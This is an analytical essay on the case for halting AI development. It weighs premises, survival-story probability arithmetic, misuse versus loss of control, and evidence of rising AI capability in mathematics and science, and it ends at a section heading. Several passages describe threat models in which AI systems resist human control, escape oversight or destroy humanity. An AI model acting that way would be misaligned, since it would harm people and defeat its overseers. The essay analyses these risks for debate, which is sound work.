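# The argument that AI progress leads to catastrophe and should be halted

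## What does the argument claim, and what must be true for it to hold?

The argument for halting the development of artificial intelligence (AI) has two parts, a warning and a remedy. The warning is that AI systems have moved from writing fluent text to doing scientific work, and that if this progress continues, they will give people knowledge that can kill on a large scale or will act on such knowledge themselves. The remedy is a collective decision to stop, which is possible because people build these systems. Catastrophe here means harm on the scale of millions of deaths or worse, up to human extinction or permanent loss of control over the future.

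The systems at issue are mostly language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train them further to follow instructions and solve problems. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations); 10^25 FLOP is ten trillion trillion operations. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a code editor or a browser. It can fix a program by opening the files, changing the code, running it and trying again when it fails, whereas a chatbot explains how to make the fix. Superintelligence means AI that substantially outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. One proposed path to it is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems.

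Misuse is harm that a person intends and an AI system helps to carry out. Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' wishes and nobody can correct the systems.

A halt means no longer making the most advanced AI systems more capable. It is a ban if it has no end and a pause if it does, like the six months that the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, asked for in 2023. A slowdown lets development continue at a deliberately reduced pace. Campaigners do not always distinguish between these terms. *Stop AI*, a primer for beginners, asks for an "indefinite global pause", which amounts to a ban until somebody says what would end it. A halt does not have to mean switching off existing systems. According to Fakti.bg's *AI Could Destroy Humanity*, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an investor in the AI company Anthropic, wants developers to stop training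 more powerful models while people keep using the current ones.

Supporters of the warning differ widely on how likely the worst outcome is. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to BNN Bloomberg's *From hallucinating AI chatbots to wiping out humanity* (2026). The computer scientist and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10–20%, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills us all at about 50%. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares come close to certainty in a 2025 book.

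### Six premises

Spelled out, the full argument needs six things to be true.

1. AI systems have moved from fluent text to substantial scientific work.
2. The rise in capability will continue.
3. Scientific ability includes weapons-relevant ability, meaning ability that would help someone make or use biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapons.
4. Safeguards and defences will not contain the result.
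5. Enough actors can agree to stop, and can deter those who do not.
6. Stopping does better than continuing with safeguards or slowing down.

Premises 1 to 4 support the warning, and premises 5 and 6 support the proposed halt. The last two concern what governments and companies can achieve, and how the results of a halt compare with those of the alternatives, so no amount of laboratory evidence about what a model can do will settle them.

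A person can accept the warning and reject the remedy, as many do. Someone who believes the warning may think that no agreement between rival states would hold, and work on defences instead. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, takes the danger seriously and asks for a slowdown. He believes that an extra year or two to make models safe before they reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, as Choe reports in *Sounding an AI Alarm*. David Krueger, an AI researcher in Montreal, thinks a slowdown is not enough, as Vennavally-Rao reports in *Human extinction ‘just a matter of time’* (2026). Amodei and Krueger share most of the warning but disagree about premise 6. Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, told the BBC that people could keep control through appropriate rules, which amounts to denying premise 4.

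One can also support a halt without predicting catastrophe, though this is less common. *Stop AI* argues that mass unemployment and the concentration of power in authoritarian governments or AI companies would each justify stopping, even without a risk of extinction.

A person can take the warning seriously without being certain of its premises. Suppose someone gives premise 1 an 80% chance of being true, and each of the next three an 80% chance if the ones before it are true. The chance that all four are true is then 0.8^4, or about 41%. That is below even odds but still very high for a harm of this size, so a critic who shows only that one premise is doubtful has not given enough reason to dismiss the warning. The case for a halt also depends on whether a halt would work. A 41% chance of danger does not make a halt worth attempting if the attempt will probably fail, or if only careful developers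 would comply and careless ones would take the lead.

### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) reduce the warning to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. For humanity to survive, at least one premise must be false, and they find two main ways each could fail.

AI systems might never become extremely powerful, either because scientific barriers stop progress (a "technical plateau") or because humanity bans the research (a "cultural plateau"). Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne doubt that a technical plateau will happen, given recent progress and the talent and money going into the field. They add that danger does not require superintelligence, since millions of systems with merely human ability might be enough if they ran much of the economy and the weapons. They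 see three obstacles to a ban: the world does not agree that AI is an existential threat, the commercial temptation to continue is strong, and each party in a race gains from carrying on while everybody shares the risk.

Alternatively, humanity might survive the arrival of extremely powerful systems. In the "alignment" story, it survives because of the systems' goals. A system with no interest in humans would be enough. But such a system would still compete with people for energy and other resources, and might resist their attempts to control it. A system that left us alone would also be useless to the company that built it, which would go back to work on one it could exploit. In the last story, "oversight", people reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying them. Every such arrangement depends on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or a shutdown switch,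 and small risks add up. An annual risk of one in a thousand, held constant for a thousand years, gives a cumulative risk of about 63%.

That last calculation depends on their unusually long time frame of a few thousand years. They also use their own definition of destruction, which covers extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices about their lives, but excludes a world that AI systems govern while people otherwise live freely. On these terms, a ban counts as a way of surviving only if it lasts for millennia. Most people who ask for a halt want something more modest. A ten-year pause, for example, can save people only by raising the odds of alignment or oversight later on.

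### The arithmetic

Humanity is destroyed, in this scheme, only if all four ways out fail. The probability is therefore a product:

P(destruction) = P(technical plateau fails) × P(ban fails, given that) × P(alignment fails, given both) × P(oversight fails, given all three)

A pessimist who gives each of the four ways out a 90% chance of failing gets about a 66% chance that all four will fail (0.9^4). Someone who gives each a 50% chance of failing gets 6.25%, and a strong optimist who gives each a 10% chance of failing gets 0.01%. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also consider uneven cases. Someone who gives the technical plateau a 10% chance of success, a ban 20%, alignment 50% and oversight 40% gets 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 21.6%.

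Because the probabilities are multiplied together, moderate disagreements about each step produce a very large disagreement about the total. The pessimist's risk is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. (The published paper mistakenly applies that ratio to the chance of survival, but 99.99% is only about three times 34%.) The three philosophers reject the strong optimist's figures and settle on a risk of at least 5%. They argue that if the two plateaus together have at most an 80% chance of saving us, there is at least a 20% chance that extremely powerful systems arrive. To bring the total risk below 5%, someone would then have to be at least 75% confident that alignment or oversight will work.

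These inputs are beliefs, not measurements. The method shows what follows from them, so the 66% in particular should not be cited as a finding.

It is also the wrong number to cite in favour of a ban, because it already includes the pessimist's guess about how likely a lasting ban is. With no ban, the pessimist's risk is 0.9^3, or about 73%. With a 50% chance of a lasting ban it is about 36%, and with a certain and permanent ban it is zero. For someone who gives every way out a 50% chance, going from no ban to a certain one lowers the risk by 12.5 percentage points. For the strong optimist, it lowers the risk by only 0.1 points. The value of a ban therefore depends on how likely one thinks the other three ways out are to fail. The calculation also leaves out any downsides of a ban.

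### When the failures are correlated

Using 0.9 for all four probabilities makes the strong assumption that the failure of one way of avoiding catastrophe is no evidence about whether the next will fail. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, illustrate the problem with ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they are perfectly correlated, in which case ten safeguards are no better than one.

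The same comparison for the four ways of surviving looks like this:

| Chance that each way out fails | All four fail, if independent | All four fail, if perfectly correlated |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01% | 10% |
| 50% | 6.25% | 50% |
| 90% | 65.6% | 90% |

Correlation between the layers' failures raises the optimist's estimate of the risk a thousandfold (top row), but the pessimist's by little more than a third (bottom row). Anyone who feels safe because there are several layers of protection is assuming, knowingly or not, that the layers fail independently.

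Even moderate correlation can make it much more likely that every way out fails. Suppose each way out fails 90% of the time in an unforgiving world and 10% of the time in a forgiving one, and nobody knows which world we are in. If the two are equally likely, each way out fails half the time overall, as in the middle row. All four fail with probability 0.5 × 0.6561 + 0.5 × 0.0001, or about 33%, which is more than five times the figure for independent failures. The product formula still gives the right answer if you raise the later factors to account for the earlier failures, but people rarely do this by instinct.

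Some of the failures are probably correlated. A race between developers makes a ban harder to agree on and makes each developer less willing to accept a slower or weaker system for the sake of safety. Dung and Mai list that unwillingness among seven general conditions under which alignment techniques can fail. They tentatively conclude that many of these conditions apply to several of the seven techniques they examined, though the techniques also differ notably. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne initially describe the challenges to their four stories as structurally independent, but later grant that the challenges to alignment and oversight overlap, because a system in conflict with people is harder both to align and to watch.

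One dependence runs the other way, because good oversight in the short run can make a ban less likely. In one example, a system in 2030 could destroy a small city, but a safety technique stops it. Nobody is alarmed, no ban follows, and by 2040 there is a system that the old technique cannot stop. Dependence of this kind can lower the chance that all four ways out fail, though not by much for the pessimist. If each succeeds 10% of the time, then at least one succeeds in at most 40% of cases, and all four fail in at least 60%.

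Leonard Dung, in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, objects that the list of four may be incomplete. For instance, many powerful AI systems might keep one another in check without human oversight. Each survival story the list omits makes the estimate too high, so the method yields an upper bound. In their replies, Cappelen and colleagues accept the point in principle and agree to add a fifth story, but they doubt that the overestimate is large. It could be larger than they suggest, since a fifth story with a 50% chance of success would cut the pessimist's estimate from 66% to 33%.

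Rory Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, disputes the step from conflict to destruction. Nation-states have clashing goals and seek power, but they don't usually wipe one another out. A system may want some power without being willing to do whatever it takes to get it. Cappelen and colleagues reply that deterrence keeps the peace between states of roughly comparable strength, and that humanity might have no way to deter a far stronger AI. This answers the analogy with states but doesn't explain why a stronger system would go as far as destruction, which the second premise needs.

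Kate Vredenburgh's *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* discusses dangers that build up slowly. For example, banks ran down their cash reserves for years, and no failure prompted stricter rules until the system reached a tipping point. If AI risk accumulates in the same way, there may be no early accident to frighten governments into a ban.

### Misuse and loss of control are separate routes

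The second premise can come true in more than one way. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne name misuse by a terrorist group and rogue AI as two of the most salient routes to destruction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) has separate headings for misuse, misalignment (systems with the wrong goals), and systemic risks such as the concentration of power. According to *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the 2025 international scientific report on AI safety covers both AI-assisted biological and chemical attacks and loss of control.

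Either misuse or loss of control could cause a catastrophe on its own, so refuting one route does not refute the argument. Suppose, for illustration, that misuse has a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe and loss of control an independent 10%. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.95 × 0.90, or 14.5%. Proving that AI systems will never act against their operators would reduce the total to 5%, but it would not reduce the risk from misuse, such as engineered pandemics.

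The two routes also call for different protections. A model that does whatever its user wants poses no problem of control but would be very useful to a terrorist, so alignment prevents misuse only if the model also refuses harmful requests. Vetting users does not protect against a system that acts on its own. A much less capable system may be enough for misuse, because a group that is already dangerous may need only modest help. If models now in use can provide that help, halting the training of new ones would not remove it.

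If a critic disproved loss of control, the warning of catastrophe would therefore still hold, though with a lower probability, and the critic would have a stronger case against the halt. If misuse were the only danger, limiting who can use the most capable models might achieve as much as stopping their development, with less sacrifice.

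## How did AI systems get from fluent text to scientific work?

The first premise of the warning is that AI systems have moved from fluent text to substantial scientific work. In 2019, GPT-2, a language model from ChatGPT's developer OpenAI, could barely write a coherent paragraph, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Between those dates, developers changed how they train and run models.

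### From predicting words to carrying out tasks

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in a text. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a fragment of one) that could come next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that came next in the training text. In symbols, training lowers the average of −log p(next token | text so far).

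GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion and used much the same method, yet it could translate, answer questions and do simple sums after a few examples in the prompt. These abilities were hard to foresee because OpenAI had trained the model only to predict text. It probably learned them because the training text includes translated passages and worked sums, which a model can predict better if it can translate or add. Researchers could forecast how quickly prediction errors would shrink as models grew, but not which abilities would appear.

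A model trained only to predict text is awkward to use. Given a question, it may continue with more questions, since lists of questions are common online. Training to follow instructions fixed much of this. People write good answers for the model to imitate and then rank the model's own answers, and further training favours the kind they rank highly. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was a hundred times larger. This suggests that the model had already gained much of its ability by learning to predict text, and that the extra training made that ability available on request. But people can only rank answers they are able to judge, and they sometimes rank an answer highly because it sounds right.

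Reinforcement learning on checkable problems gets around this. The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. In mathematics the program compares the final answer with the correct one, and in programming it runs the code against tests. Nobody has to write out the reasoning. It wasn't obvious this would work, because a score given only at the end doesn't show which step went wrong, and a model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. By the 2020s, though, models trained on text succeeded just often enough. The Chinese company DeepSeek, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), skipped the usual stage of imitating human answers and went straight to this kind of training. Accuracy on a hard American school mathematics exam rose from 15.6% to 71%.

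Models trained like this write long stretches of working before they answer, and abandon approaches that fail. Developers could therefore improve answers by using more computation at answering time, instead of relying mostly on training larger models. OpenAI's first such "reasoning" model, o1, scored 74% on the same exam with one attempt per problem and 93% when a scoring program chose among 1,000 attempts, according to OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024). By September 2026 OpenAI was running a model for about 88 hours on a single problem, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

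The last step was to connect models to tools. In an agent, ordinary software runs the commands that the model writes, adds the output to the model's text and prompts the model for the next one. Many researchers doubted that this would work for long tasks because errors accumulate. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its chance of finishing without an error falls to one half after about 69 steps. At 99.9% per step, that takes about 693 steps. A tenfold cut in the error rate therefore makes feasible tasks about ten times longer, even though reliability per step rises by less than one percentage point. Agents can also recover from errors, since the model receives the error message when a program fails.

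### Measuring the length of tasks

METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, has tracked the combined effect of these steps since 2025. Its measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR needed tasks easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for its successors, so it combined three collections. One consisted of 66 small steps in software work that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, and the hardest contained problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. People attempted the tasks against the clock and models then attempted the same tasks. METR fits a curve to each model's results:

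P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, since the formula gives a 50% chance of success when t equals h. A model with a horizon of 16 hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours, though the model's own working time may differ.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
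|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | spring 2026 | at least 16 hours |

From GPT-4 to Mythos Preview, the time horizon grew more than 270-fold in about three years. The values for GPT-4 and GPT-5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and a correction two months later lowered the figures for recent models by up to a fifth. The values for GPT-3.5, o1 and Opus 4.6 come from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

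The newest estimates are the least certain. METR's range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving METR with little evidence of its upper limit. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from Faster, Please!, explains that Mythos Preview reached the edge of what the test could measure.

Several people have checked whether the trend is a product of the method. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, using more realistic uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less stable, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. He could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which might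 change the doubling time too.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statistician William Fithian dropped METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. Across 228 tasks and 26 models, he found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes but rises almost steadily outside that range. Extending an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. This makes progress in 2023 and 2024 look less impressive and progress since then look more impressive.

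A more basic objection is that the tasks cover only programming and AI research, as The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin adds that a program scores every task, that mistakes rarely carry a penalty, and that the agent never has to deal with other agents. He also thinks METR timed too few people and drew too many of them from its own circle.

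OpenAI's internal figures support the suspicion that real work is harder. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. If the task length at which agents succeed half the time is near four hours for real work, it is at most about a quarter of the 16 hours that an older model reached on METR's tasks. This ratio is rough because the tasks and time estimates differ. The technology writer Ramez Naam concludes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the well-known charts badly overstate what AI systems can do at work. Still, success on OpenAI's real tasks doubled in seven months, which fits rapid progress from a lower starting point.

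A second measurement is FrontierMath, a set of problems written by professional mathematicians, each with a definite answer that a program can check. The research institute Epoch AI built it so that models could not just recall the answers. Problems in the hardest level, Tier 4, take specialists a long time. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch declared the tier exhausted as a test, as QbitAI reported in *The Last High Wall of AI Mathematics Has Fallen!* (2026).

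The two scores come from different versions of the benchmark. In June 2026 Epoch corrected errors affecting 42% of all FrontierMath problems and reduced Tier 4 to 43 problems. Faulty answer keys may have held the early scores down, but they cannot explain the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems were faulty and no model could score on them, the best score on the sound ones would have been only about 9% (5/0.58). A more serious limit is that the benchmark requires only a correct final answer to a problem that someone else has chosen and that has an answer. In research, mathematicians have to prove their results and choose problems without knowing whether they have an answer.

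### Claims of mathematical discovery

A discovery must be both new and correct, and OpenAI has had trouble with each requirement. In October 2025 a manager there announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that GPT-5 had only found published solutions he had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. OpenAI's researchers admitted the mistake.

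Seven months later an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. This result impressed outsiders, including the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who had once tried and failed to disprove the conjecture himself, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. In August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. The inadequate citation denies earlier researchers credit and makes the AI's contribution look larger than it was.

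On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. They came from an internal test of an unreleased model on about 4,000 problems. If each family answers one problem, about 9% of the problems led to something OpenAI judged worth publishing. Most results followed one fixed procedure and used computation equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The exceptions include two of the most striking results, on the Riemann zeta function and a case of the Hodge conjecture.

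The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. About 42% of the main results have a machine-checked version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). The rest need expert readers and are hard to read. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that one mathematician found a favourite problem on the list and told a colleague that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown the paper in the bin.

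An independent panel of mathematicians consulted by OpenAI said the batch contains solutions to "hundreds" of open questions but has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. OpenAI did not publish its prompts, so outsiders can check the proofs but not how much help the model had. Even if many more manuscripts fail, hundreds of new results from a largely uniform procedure would be far beyond what any model could do a year earlier.

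### The Riemann hypothesis

The strongest evidence came on 20 November 2026, when the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which begins as the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … and extends to complex values of s. It states that the function equals zero only at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at values of s with real part 1/2. Where these zeros lie determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

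Alpöge wrote the proof in about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. Formalising mathematics used to be slow work. *From Trust to Verification* (Simons Foundation, 2026) describes volunteers who worked on a far older theorem piece by piece at weekends.

A proof in Lean can still mislead if its author formalised the wrong statement or slipped in an unproven assumption, or if a bug in the checker let an error through. On 21 November the organisation that develops Lean and the one that supports Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, ruled out these problems as far as anyone reasonably can. Two tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the version in Mathlib, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025)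 had described that formal statement the year before, so Alpöge did not choose what counted as the hypothesis. The verifiers found no extra assumptions, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had not decided by December whether Alpöge qualifies. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians, so the delay does not indicate doubt about the logic.

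Outsiders have not checked how much of the work Claude did. The only account comes from Alpöge, an Anthropic employee who published in the week the company listed its shares, and he used a version of Claude that others cannot run. In a letter quoted in Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he chose the two ideas to combine and steered Claude to the right setting, after which it "far outpaced" him. The project took about six weeks. By this account, an expert and a model did together what neither had managed alone. In August, Anthropic had asked Claude about the same hypothesis and got only a lesser result on the zeta function, which the company's own mathematicians checked.

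James Maynard at Oxford was excited by the result but noted that no human yet fully understands the proof. *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026) reports that Brian Conrad criticised Alpöge for releasing something he did not fully understand himself. Conrad had supervised a mathematician who wrote a rival, unfinished proof without AI, but his complaint is fair in mathematics, where a proof is supposed to explain. It does little to weaken the warning, because a result that works can be dangerous whether or not anyone understands why it works.

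Few people expected the proof so soon. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Forecasters with strong track records gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of Clay's prize problems by the end of 2026, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

### Outside pure mathematics

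Claims about other sciences are weaker, partly because fewer outsiders have been able to check them. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos 5 had designed more efficient quantum circuits, the sequences of operations a quantum computer performs, for eight computational tasks. The model proposed a design, an automated evaluator scored it, and the model tried again without human input between rounds. Anthropic says some designs beat published ones by a factor of ten or more.

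On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had helped develop a new algorithm relating to lattice-based cryptography, which protects data by relying on hard problems about grids of points in many dimensions. The company now has less long-term confidence in parts of two major encryption standards. Independent cryptographers agree with Anthropic that the method poses no practical threat today, according to Business Standard. Their agreement is little evidence of how much the models contributed.

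Anthropic's enzyme claim is closer to what most people mean by science. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude found the system with only high-level direction from the company's scientists. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours, collected more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and picked 20 for a closer look. One agent noticed a row of short repeated sequences beside two genes in viruses that infect bacteria. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

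The enzyme was already known. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, Anthropic claims that Claude was apparently the first to recognise the repeats and a further protein as parts of a larger system. Nobody yet knows what the system does. Human scientists carried out all the experiments, and the paper appeared without peer review. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing", but Anthropic itself released his comment.

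A few days later an expert at the University of Copenhagen questioned whether Claude had made the discovery independently. He said that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that Anthropic's finding matched the team's work, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). This does not prove that Anthropic's agents drew on the team's research, since two teams can notice the same thing in the same public DNA data. But if the Copenhagen account is right, people had already made the discovery before Claude did, and the strongest remaining claim is about Claude's speed.

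There is a similar dispute over OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns fluid flow. Alpöge and a colleague, Tristan Buckmaster, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies. As more scientists use these companies' tools on unpublished work, it becomes harder to establish what a model discovered by itself.

Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI Agents Conduct Open-Ended AI Research?* (2026), avoided this problem by using unpublished questions. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions from papers intended for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves. The original authors then judged the results and rejected both. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar result. The test covered only two questions, authors may be hard on rival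 answers to their own questions, and developers have since released stronger models. Even so, independent researchers designed the test and qualified people judged the whole work, which was not true of most of the successes.

In November, METR found the same weakness using a new set of longer, more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, but progress stayed exponential on tasks with checkable answers.

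### Why checkable work came first

A machine that can check answers helps at nearly every stage. During training, it can score millions of attempts at little cost. When the model is used, it can pick out a correct answer from many wrong ones. If a model solves a problem on 1% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in 500 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%. Without a checker, somebody has to find the correct answers among hundreds of plausible wrong ones. A checker also catches an agent's mistakes before the next step builds on them.

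It may take years to learn whether a research direction was a good choice, and experts may still disagree. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should extend to "anything you can definitely test", which he says includes making better AI. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that they don't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming. These views conflict less than they seem to, because much valuable work is in fields where people could build a good automatic test but haven't yet.

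Checkability is only part of the explanation. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users, even though code is supposed to be the easy case. Large systems have requirements that no test captures, and their maintainers know things they never wrote down.

Laboratory science has tests, but they are slow. If a program can check a proposed design in ten seconds and an experiment takes a week, a year allows about three million consecutive rounds of trial and correction with the program and 52 with the experiment. A laboratory can run many experiments at once, but it has to wait for each round to finish before learning from it, and the results are noisy. In the enzyme search, the agents went through the database in under a day, but people now have to do laboratory experiments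 to find out what the system does.

AI can reduce the number of experiments needed. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that Claude models designed proteins to bind to 15 chosen targets, and more than 20% of the designs succeeded overall. At a 20% success rate, a laboratory that tests ten independent designs has an 89% chance of finding at least one that works (1 − 0.8^10). But the rate varied from 90% for some targets to 0% for others, so the overall rate does not apply to every target. Scientists had also already studied most of the targets extensively.

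Premise 1 is therefore true of mathematics and much of programming, where outsiders have confirmed results that experts had thought were years away. In laboratory science, the evidence so far supports only the narrower claim that AI systems can search data and propose candidates much faster than people can. Amodei has not ruled out letting Claude operate laboratory equipment, with safeguards. That would save human labour, but cells would take just as long to grow.

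## Will the rise in capability continue?

After leaving Google in 2023, Geoffrey Hinton gave a simple reason to expect far more capable AI. He told the New York Times to compare the technology with what it had been five years earlier: "Take the difference and propagate it forwards. That's scary." Tamlyn Hunt, who supports a moratorium, quotes the remark in Scientific American's *Here's Why AI May Be Extremely Dangerous*.

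Premise 2 requires only that capability keeps rising, not that the rise accelerates. There are three reasons to believe it. Progress has followed a fairly regular trend for years. The inputs behind that progress (computing power, better algorithms and the money to pay for both) are still growing. And AI systems have begun to speed up AI research, so extrapolating from the past could underestimate future progress.

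### Extending the trend

METR's time horizons put numbers on Hinton's argument. By spring 2026 the best model had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 3.4 doublings from 16. METR originally estimated one doubling every seven months, and several recent estimates are close to four months. At four months per doubling, models would reach month-long tasks after about 14 months, in mid-2027. At seven months per doubling, they would take about 24 months, until spring 2028.

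The answer depends heavily on the starting point. OpenAI's agents succeeded on slightly under half of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. If the horizon for real work is about four hours, and grows at the same rate, the wait is longer:

| Starting horizon | Doublings to 167 hours | At four months each | At seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours (METR's tasks, spring 2026) | 3.4 | 14 months | 24 months |
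| 4 hours (OpenAI's research tasks, October 2026) | 5.4 | 22 months | 38 months |

The second row puts month-long tasks between summer 2028 and the end of 2029.

A 50% success rate is also a low standard for a month's work. In METR's formula, if b is 1, a model with a 167-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of about 42 hours. Raising its success rate on month-long tasks to 80% would take two doublings of the horizon, or another 8 to 14 months. A month of research also requires somebody to decide what is worth doing.

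In September 2026 more than 20 researchers published a joint paper on a possible intelligence explosion, a runaway acceleration in AI capability. Exame reported that some of their extrapolations, which they call tentative, have AI automating months-long research projects by mid-2028. That fits the simple calculation, which has AI reaching three-month projects (about 500 hours, or five doublings from 16 hours) in late 2027 at the faster rate and early 2029 at the slower one.

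Neither calculation shows why the trend has held or whether it will change. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributes to reasoning models.

If a new training method caused the acceleration, the faster pace may last only while that method is cheap to expand. If reinforcement learning takes up 1% of a training budget, a developer can increase it tenfold and pay only 9% more in total. Once it takes up half the budget, another tenfold increase multiplies the total cost by 5.5. The philosopher Toby Ord, who has written a series on AI and computation, expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+".

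### How far the inputs can grow

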